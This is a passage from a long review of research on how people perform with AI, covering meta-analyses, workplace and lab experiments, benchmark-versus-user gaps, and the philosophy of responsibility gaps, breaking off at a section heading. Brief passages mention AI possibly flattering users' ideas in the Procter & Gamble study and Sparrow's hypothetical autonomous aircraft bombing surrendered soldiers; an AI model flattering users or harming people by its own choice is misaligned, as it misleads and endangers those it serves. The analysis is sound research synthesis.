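In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most used older AI, such as programs that classify images. All measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). If only the quality of the work had mattered, it would generally have been better to use just the person or just the AI.

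In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a successor, AutoAnalysis, which covers only generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The two analyses share almost no studies, but their results are similar:

| | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
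| Comparisons behind the augmentation figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve and vary equally in the groups being compared, an augmentation of 0.53 means that a random person with AI would beat a random person without it about 65% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a synergy of −0.35 means that a random result from the combination would beat one from the better partner alone about 40% of the time.

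The two AutoAnalysis figures, 0.53 and 0.35, come from different sets of experiments, so their sum, 0.88, is not a valid estimate of AI's lead over people. The augmentation figure draws on 451 experiments, but only 54 of them also tested the AI alone, so about seven in eight can't show whether the person was needed.

Results varied widely between experiments. Statisticians measure this with *I²*, roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. In AutoAnalysis it was 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. The experiments used different people, tasks, AI systems and ways of working together, so the average synergy of −0.35 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. A few extreme results also lowered the average. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments, average synergy rose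 to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

### A review run by AI agents

A review like the 2024 one takes so much work that researchers rarely update it. In AutoAnalysis, AI agents do most of this work and repeat it on a schedule as new papers come out.

The process began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. An agent looks up every paper that cites an included study or is cited by one, which has brought the total to 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra then tried to find and read each full paper, accepted 420, and copied out their average scores, standard deviations and numbers of participants. Each accepted paper becomes a starting point for the next search.

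The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, recheck a random 30 at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. The mismatches on full papers arose because the model couldn't access the text. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

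Finding no mistakes in 30 papers is encouraging, but the error rate across all the papers could still be as high as about 10%. Models from different companies may also make the same errors. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as a "sanity check" and call for larger independent audits. If the agents wrongly rejected an eligible paper early on, it would never reach the later stages, where someone might have noticed the mistake.

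The results also depend on which papers were included, and AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for estimating the number of missing studies gave an estimate of zero, but the true average could still be somewhat below 0.53.

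### When combinations do better

In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was +0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. In over 95% of the human-AI systems studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

A stronger AI still helps the person using it. In AutoAnalysis, as in the earlier analysis, augmentation was larger when the AI outperformed the human. An employer that adopts a more accurate AI system could therefore see its staff's performance improve while synergy falls.

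The kind of task also mattered. In 2024, average synergy was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The second figure rests on only 34 comparisons and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two was statistically significant. One possible reason is that creative work mixes parts that need inspiration with routine parts that AI can fill in. Another, suggested by the experiments in AutoAnalysis, is that the combination had a lower standard to beat at creative tasks, where AI was about level with people, than at decisions, where AI was clearly ahead.

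Dividing the work also looks promising. Only 3 of the 106 older experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they are very weak evidence. AutoAnalysis found both more augmentation and more synergy where people and AI divided the work. But "more" synergy could still mean a smaller loss, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Testing ten features that make no difference gives about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result, so the synergy finding (*p* = 0.031) needs confirming in an experiment that randomly assigns people to divided or shared work.

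### Feedback and explanations

Many developers hoped that people would use AI better if it explained its answers. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this is because the participants had little chance to learn whether the explanations were any good.

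They went back to all 74 papers and recorded what the participants experienced. A typical study had one session of 30 trials, no practice and no *outcome feedback*, which means telling people the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback to some participants. The researchers then compared average synergy:

| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
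| All, with feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The idea is plausible. For example, an AI system might mark a spot on a mammogram and explain that the spot's edge looks irregular. A radiologist who later finds out that such spots are usually harmless can learn to discount that explanation. Without this feedback, the explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

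The evidence for it is weak, though. The intervals are wide, and both intervals for comparisons with feedback include zero. The most favorable figure comes from only 24 comparisons. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the ones that gave it may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, and the effects stayed in the same direction in all 12 versions. This strengthens the evidence, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. About three quarters of the comparisons with feedback came from conditions without explanations, where feedback made no clear difference.

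*Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, suggests that the earlier verdict on human-AI teams was "overly pessimistic". That may turn out to be right, but the researchers call their results correlational and ask for experiments. These need not be very large. The estimated effect of feedback when the AI gives explanations is 0.60, and by the rule of thumb of 16/*d*² people per group, an experiment could detect a difference of that size with about 45 people in each group.

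Learning to trust a better AI isn't enough for synergy. In three studies with data on each trial, Berger and colleagues found that participants increasingly followed the better-performing AI if they had information that let them recognise it. To beat the AI, people also have to learn which of its answers to reject, which is harder when feedback comes late or not at all. A radiologist, for example, may not find out for months that a scan that looked normal showed an early cancer.

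### Ordering stock with a language model

Some combinations do beat both partners. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a class play a game about managing a shop's stock. In each round, players saw what was in stock, what was on order and how much customers had recently wanted, then decided how much more to order. The demand figures came from real clothing sales at H&M. A player's score was

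**Score = (profit on items sold − cost of storing leftovers) / (profit if every customer got what they wanted, with no leftovers)**

or zero if this was negative. Suppose a coat earns $4 when sold and costs $1 to store, and 100 customers want one. A shop that has 120 coats makes $400 − $20 = $380 out of a possible $400, a score of 0.95. A shop that has only 70 makes $280 and scores 0.70.

Each player tried up to three arrangements, one per game. In one, they saw what a standard stock-control formula recommended. In another, they also saw the recommendation of a language model that had seen the formula's. In the third, the language model placed the orders and the player could send it advice. The researchers also ran the formula and the language model on the same games without a person, repeating the language model's runs 100 times per game:

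| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.38 |
| Language model using the formula, no person | 0.48 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.47 |
| Person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.53 |
| Language model, with optional written advice from a person every four rounds | 0.46 |

People who saw both recommendations beat the better baseline by about 10%. People who could only send the model occasional advice did no better than the model alone. So how much control a person has may matter as much as whether they take part, although a better way of giving advice might change this.

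An average gain like this can appear even if nobody beats both their own score and the AI's. For example, two players might score 40 and 60 alone, and an AI might score 50. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 50 and 60. Their average is then 55, which is higher than both the AI's score and the players' average alone, which are each 50.

Baek and colleagues therefore also compared people's results to the better of their own score and the AI's. On this stricter measure, the average gains in the three games were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022, and only the first was clearly different from zero. The average across the games was about 0.019, compared with 0.050 on the usual measure. So a good part of the 10% may come from weaker players copying the model and stronger ones ignoring it.

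Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so the researchers couldn't observe who gained. But they proved a minimum for how many people must have:

**Share who gain ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)**

Here *F_a(t)* is the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most *t*, and *F_b(t)* is the share who score at most *t* when working with the AI. If the better of the two separate scores is 0.5 or less for 70% of people, but only 30% score that low when working with the AI, then at least 40% gained from working with it. The estimated minimums for the three games were 60%, 30% and 36%, but these are rough because only about 20 people played each game in each arrangement. They also don't count the people who did worse with the AI. In the second game, at least 30% seem to have gained even though the average score fell slightly.

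According to the records of the games, people helped by changing their orders after sudden jumps in demand, and by ordering fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. In one game, some orders never arrived but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The language model sometimes failed to notice, and people ordered more to make up for the missing orders. People helped because they and the model missed different things, as a combination requires. They weren't contributing a separate human skill, since the model was also capable of all this reasoning.

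The "person alone" in this experiment had the formula's help. That is realistic for a shop that already uses such a formula, but it doesn't show how well people would do without any help. The researchers also tested the formula and Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model that Google has since superseded, on 1,320 simulated stock problems without people. The formula scored 0.45, the model 0.49 and the model using the formula 0.54. A second program might therefore provide some of what a person adds, and a newer model might detect the missing orders by itself.

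### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that was closer to ordinary work. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a maker of household products, spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

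| Who did the work | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared with AI. Pairs with AI had the most top-rated proposals, though their advantage over pairs without AI could be due to chance, both in top ratings (*p* = 0.19) and in average quality (*p* = 0.24).

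The experiment shows augmentation but can't show synergy, because it didn't test AI alone. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. The published results could mean that GPT-4 alone would have done almost as well as the people who used it, or that its ideas were poor until someone with years in the business chose and corrected them.

Longer proposals may also have impressed the experts. People without AI wrote about 380 words on average, and those with AI wrote more than twice as much. The researchers found no link between length and quality among people who worked without AI, but we can't infer from this how experts react to a 900-word proposal.

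People may be better at choosing among ideas without AI. Everyone in the experiment wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and about 20% for random choice. The researchers suggest that the AI may have flattered people's ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped to write them. The ideas chosen with AI were still better, because AI had improved all five. A company might therefore benefit from having people generate ideas with AI and then discuss without AI which ones to pursue, but the experiment didn't test this.

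### A partner that moves too fast

Coordination can fail even when both partners are good at a task. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, studied this with *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks sharing a kitchen make onion soup, plate it and deliver it. Participants recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk played 20 rounds with another person or an AI.

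The AI was a small program that had learned the game by playing with copies of itself. In one study it acted at its natural speed, on every frame of the game. In the other it was identical except that it waited as long between actions as people do. The researchers divided the number of soups that mixed teams delivered by the number delivered by a pair of people or a pair of AIs, whichever did better, so a ratio below 1 means no synergy. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slowed one.

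Slowing the AI seems to have helped a great deal, but it also weakened the comparison team, as an invented example shows:

| Soups delivered (invented) | Two people | Two AIs | Person and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 20 | 100 | 13 | 0.13 |
| Slowed AI | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

The ratio rises almost sixfold here, although the mixed team delivers only two more soups. The real mixed teams may have improved by much more than two soups, but we can't tell from the ratio. They still delivered fewer soups than pairs of people or pairs of slowed AIs.

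How the partners shared the work is better evidence that speed matters. People did more than the fast AI on all three jobs, but when the AI was slowed, the partners specialised, with the AI doing more of the onions and people doing more of the plating and delivery. These clearer roles still did not produce synergy, so a division of labour that arises during the work may need more than good timing to succeed.

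The fast AI was trained only with partners as fast as itself, which may explain why it worked badly with people. Roessling and colleagues suggest training AI with partners of many speeds. Their result may not apply to language models, which usually wait for the user to reply, but an AI agent that changes many files while a programmer is still reading the first one could cause a similar problem.

### What these designs can show

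The three experiments differ in what they tested:

| Experiment | Participants | AI alone tested? | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | 69 people in a class | Yes, 100 runs per game | Yes, on average |
| Procter & Gamble | 791 employees | No | Unknown |
| Overcooked | 300 online workers | Yes, as pairs of AIs | No |

Testing the AI alone is usually cheap compared with recruiting people, so it is odd that so few researchers do it. It does require some care. At Procter & Gamble, the AI's score would have depended on how well someone wrote its instructions. The 54 experiments in AutoAnalysis that tested AI alone may also differ from the rest. For example, researchers may be more likely to include the test when they expect the AI to do well, which would make average synergy look worse than it is in general.

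Measured synergy is also biased slightly downward, because it compares the combination with whichever partner scored higher in the experiment. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead, and the combination is then compared with a score raised by luck. With 50 participants or runs behind each score, this would lower measured synergy by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. The bias mostly disappears when one partner is clearly better, so it probably explains only a small part of the −0.35.

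Most of the experiments are short. A session of 30 cases or a one-day workshop may end before people work out when the AI is wrong, or before they get careless and stop checking, so longer experiments could find better or worse results. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages don't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

Many experiments use online workers, who may know little about the task or have little reason to care about it. In the Overcooked study, the researchers recruited 436 people but excluded nearly a third, for reasons such as missing data or not doing any of the cooking. AutoAnalysis found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Experiments with online workers may therefore underestimate how much AI helps professionals, although the two groups also tend to do different tasks.

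The AI in published experiments is often out of date. The peer-reviewed version of the Procter & Gamble study appeared in 2026, two years after the experiment, and by then GPT-4 was far behind the best models. AutoAnalysis has the same delay because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers. Newer models would probably raise augmentation but lower synergy. The fall in average synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 fits this, but the intervals overlap, and the two analyses covered different kinds of AI and tasks.

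Both analyses also leave out some of the work where combining a person with AI could help most. The 2024 analysis included only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, and AutoAnalysis still needs a score for the person alone. If someone who can't program builds a working app with AI, there may be no sensible score for that person alone, and the result won't appear in either average.

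## Does a model's own score predict what people achieve with it?

A hospital can't use a pooled average to decide which of two programs to buy, and often it has only the programs' scores when tested alone. If those scores already show which program helps people more, team evaluations add little. The two sides disagree most directly about whether the scores do show this, and researchers can test it by giving the same questions to a model alone and to people using it.

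### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. The questions came in five sets, three of them in mathematics. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, earning ten cents for each right answer. On those nine, some workers used the chatbot from the start, while others had to try each question themselves first. Kong and colleagues used the experiment's data to study correlation neglect.

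Chang and colleagues also tested the models alone, in two ways. In the "letter-only" test, the model had to reply with just A, B, C or D, as on many leaderboards. In the "free-text" test, it could write whatever it liked, and a second model then picked out its answer. These are the averages, weighting each subject by its number of questions:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter-only | 71% | 39% | 32 points |
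| Model alone, free-text | 87% | 64% | 23 points |
| People who went straight to the chatbot | 78% | 69% | 9 points |
| People who tried the question first | 78% | 73% | 6 points |

People without a chatbot got about 60% right.

The solo tests ranked the two models correctly. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o did better in all five sets of questions. But the solo tests greatly exaggerated the gap, putting it at 23 or 32 points when it was 9 among users. Someone deciding whether GPT-4o is worth a higher price would want to know the gap among users.

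Some of the error comes from the letter-only format. Averaged over subjects and models, letter-only scores differed from what people achieved with the models by 21 points, and free-text scores by 10. A developer could therefore halve the error by using free-text answers, without recruiting any participants.

Solo scores were worse at predicting which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's free-text accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If users had simply been getting the model's answers, the correlation would have been around 0.9. Even a formula that used both the model's accuracy and the accuracy of people working alone reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

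### Where the information gets lost

Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the user got a question wrong although the model always got it right by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer, and the user failed to use it, in only 36% of these conversations. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in the other 43%.

The problems usually began with the user's first message. In 69% of these GPT-4o conversations, that message didn't closely copy the question, and users often left out something the model needed. For example, a user might ask which number doesn't round to 500 without adding "to the nearest hundred".

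The experiment made this more likely because it stopped people from copying and pasting the question. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has to put their own question into words. The restriction is realistic for a patient describing a headache, but not for a lawyer who can upload the whole contract.

Users also sometimes did better than the model, correctly answering questions that it almost never got right alone. In nearly half of the conversations where this happened, the model had given them the right answer, apparently helped by the way they asked.

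Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a much larger gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

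| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one on either measure.

Information was lost at two points. Many users described the symptoms incompletely, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations, instead of nearly all. Then, in about half of those conversations, the user left the condition out of their final answer. The models tended to suggest several conditions, and users couldn't tell which to take seriously. Multiple-choice questions don't reveal this second problem, because the chatbot usually gives one answer.

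The participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill, and all three models are now old. Still, anyone who had seen only the 94.9% score would have expected these chatbots to help a lot.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

The idea that a model's accuracy on its own is the wrong target is older than chatbots. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) develops it for programs that give a recommendation and a confidence level. The user either accepts the recommendation or solves the case from scratch, which takes effort.

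A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the case costs λ points of effort, and the user gets it right with probability *a*. A rational user accepts the recommendation when the program's confidence is at least

***a* − λ / (1 + β)**

Suppose a radiologist never makes mistakes, but reading a scan costs half a point, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%. Compare two programs on 100 scans:

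| Invented example | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scans it is sure about (all right) | 60 | 70 |
| Scans it is unsure about | 40, of which 28 right | 30, of which 15 right |
| Accuracy alone | 88% | 85% |
| Team's points | 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 | 70 + 30 × 0.5 = 85 |

P is more accurate, but its advantage comes entirely from scans that the radiologist will read anyway. Q saves the radiologist ten readings.

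Bansal and colleagues then trained programs to maximise the team's expected points instead of their own accuracy. They tested two types of program on two artificial datasets and four real ones about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected points, which they calculated from the program's confidence, rose in 10 of the 12 cases. But when they calculated points from whether the final decisions were right, the points fell in 9 of the 12, including every case with real data.

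On one of the credit datasets and the reoffending data, the new programs scored exactly 0.5 points per case, the same score the simulated user would get by solving every case alone. Training had apparently lowered these programs' confidence so much that the user ignored them. No people took part in the study. The paper proves that the most accurate program can be the worse teammate, but it is weak evidence that this happens often or that developers know how to train a better teammate.

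### Better models, but no better reports

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested a much wider range of models with people. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did work tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the strongest scored between 5 and 6. But people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the work of the weaker models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and made the work of the strongest models worse.

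This is odd because a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay. Someone with one of the best models could often have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged. Merali thinks people stopped once the work seemed good enough. They may also have given the models worse instructions than the researcher did, as in ChatBench, or failed to recognise that the model's version was better than theirs.

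Each year of model progress cut the time people spent per task by about 8%. A manager could therefore have used the models' solo scores as a rough guide to which model would make reports cheaper, but not to which would make them better.

### Experienced programmers

By early 2025, models did well on many programming benchmarks, and most people expected them to speed up programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it chose Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

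The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add.

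Becker and colleagues didn't score AI alone on all the tasks in their trial, but they mention early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by itself. It usually left out things the projects required, such as documentation, tests or the right style. A benchmark that only runs the code would count many of these solutions as successes, even though a developer would still have to finish them.

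METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) published the results and warned readers not to rely on them:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

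(METR writes the 18% as a negative number. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the original developers' result as "essentially unchanged", which seems to mistake the speedup for another slowdown.)

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves a quarter of the developer's time. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

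Timing had also become harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data with assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed how wrong people can be about how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

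Workplace records have a different problem, because one person's higher output can create more work for others. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a software company. Individuals were getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and the rate of incidents had all grown several times faster than individual output.

The first trial is good evidence that benchmark scores can mislead even experts about whether AI saves time. The second shows that a team evaluation can also fail.

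### Skill with AI as a separate ability

The result of a team evaluation also depends on who takes part. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data to find out whether people who do well alone also do well with AI. They gave each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. The chance of a right answer is

**Alone: 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))**

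**With AI: 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))**

where β is how hard the question is for people alone and γ is how much AI changes its difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of only 0.34. Someone one standard deviation above average alone would be expected to be about a third of a standard deviation above average with AI. Most participants answered only three questions alone, though, and among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64, so the two abilities may be more closely related than 0.34 indicates. But a statistical model that treated them as separate abilities still predicted answers better than one that treated them as a single ability.

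Weaker participants gained the most from AI, and the variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without it. This is partly because the best participants had little room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

Riedl and Weidmann think people who are good with AI are better at working out what information it has and what they need to give it. They had language models rate users' messages for signs of this skill. Users with higher ratings tended to get better results with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to results alone. This fits the conversations in which users left out crucial facts. However, the interval for the difference only just excludes zero, and a well-written request may get a high rating even if its writer wasn't thinking about the AI's point of view.

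They also report that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, but this result depends on how the model is tested alone. Their solo scores of 71% and 39% match ChatBench's letter-only test. People with GPT-4o scored lower than the model's free-text score, as Kong and colleagues also found. People with Llama still beat its free-text score, 69% to 64%.

Testers who recruit excellent radiologists may not get people who are good at using AI, and those who recruit mostly keen AI users may overstate what ordinary staff would gain. Testers could first give everyone a few practice cases with AI, then assign a similar mix of people to each product. They might also ask participants how confident they are, since Caplin, Li and colleagues found that people who judge their own ability accurately make better use of AI's help.

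### Whether newer models close the gap

If users leave out important facts, a model's performance should drop less if it asks for them. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 recent models on asking for missing facts and seven other aspects of teamwork. In one set of tasks, a teammate has the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realise it matters, like a patient who doesn't think to mention a stiff neck. The model passes if it gets the fact and the team reaches the right answer. Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that the model could solve when it had all the facts.

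The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests on average, while models with open weights passed 30%. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94%, and Grok 4.7 passed only 24%. So the best models are now good at asking for missing information, at least from this kind of teammate.

Real users may be harder to help. The teammate followed a script, and the rest of the team were language models. When the teammate with the key fact became upset and withdrew, the leading models passed only 45% of the tests. Better questions also wouldn't stop people from making a good report worse, as Merali's participants did. Researchers would need to repeat ChatBench or the Oxford experiment with current models to find out how far the gap has closed.

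Wu and colleagues found that a model's general capability predicts much of its teamwork score, but that models with almost the same capability can differ by up to 11 points on that score.

### When a solo score is enough

A model's solo score is a reasonable way to choose between two systems when one is far ahead, as GPT-4o was in ChatBench. It is also more useful when people can give the model the whole problem and use its answer unchanged. It is a poor predictor when users have to describe the problem from memory, choose among several suggestions or finish the work themselves. Even when solo scores rank systems correctly, they may not be good predictors of how much people will gain from using those systems.

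Leading models often have similar solo scores. In ChatBench, the gap between the models shrank to roughly a third of its size when people used them. If that held elsewhere, a 3-point lead in solo scores would shrink to about 1 point with users. When people get about 80% of questions right, detecting a 1-point difference takes around 25,000 answers per model, by the usual rule of thumb. Few hospitals would pay for a test that large, and such a small difference would hardly matter to them.

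An 11-point difference in how well two models help people would matter, and a trial could detect it with only about 200 answers per model, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A buyer choosing between models with similar solo scores can therefore learn something useful by testing them with a few dozen of its own staff.

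## Who can be held responsible

Suppose the hospital runs such a trial and buys the program that did better. Six months later, the program and a radiologist both miss a patient's cancer. The patient will want to know who is responsible, and no one can determine that from the trial.

Greater accuracy wouldn't settle the question either. Junior doctors are held responsible for their many mistakes, while nobody holds a pocket calculator responsible for anything, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Computers now help make many such decisions, and philosophers disagree about whether this leaves some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

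### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

| Kind | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Something contributed to the outcome | The program gave the tumour a low score |
| Moral | Someone deserves blame or praise | The radiologist was reading messages instead of looking at the scan |
| Legal | The law makes someone pay, put things right or accept punishment | The hospital owes the patient compensation |

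A storm can be causally responsible for a death without deserving blame, and a company may have to pay for harm that none of its staff could have prevented.

People are usually considered morally responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew what they were doing, two conditions that go back to Aristotle. Someone who lacked control or knowledge at the time can still be responsible because of what they did or failed to do earlier. A drunk driver may have had no real control at the moment of the crash but did control whether to drink, and ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have checked.

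Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that responsibility is owed to the people affected by a decision, who may demand reasons for it. A radiologist who can only tell the patient that the program gave the scan a low score has barely explained the decision.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm caused through an AI system for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument goes roughly like this:

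1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines learn while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control them.
3. Such a machine will sometimes do harm even though its maker and operator were careful.
4. It would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for that harm, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

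One of his examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day a lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting. The maker can reply that the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them. The lifts learn by making mistakes, so nobody could have prevented every mistake.

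Matthias doesn't think it helps to reply that makers can at least know how often their machines go wrong, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't tell anyone what a particular lift will do. He also rejects having an expert check every output. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist is useful because nobody there can check it.

The second premise holds only to some extent for today's AI. Most models' weights stay fixed after release, so a developer can test the same model that a hospital will use. But nobody can tell from the weights how a model will treat an unusual case, and a harness that saves notes can change how the AI system behaves from one week to the next.

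Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It isn't a malfunction, since the aircraft knows they have surrendered and has its reasons. Sparrow goes through the candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. An autonomous machine can also, by design, make choices they didn't predict.
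- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery that may land off target. But a shell doesn't pick its target. The more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.
- The machine can't be responsible unless people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires that it could suffer in a way that moves us.

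He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame themselves.

Sparrow then adds the moral premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He says an army that did so would be treating its enemies "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

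### Replies to the argument

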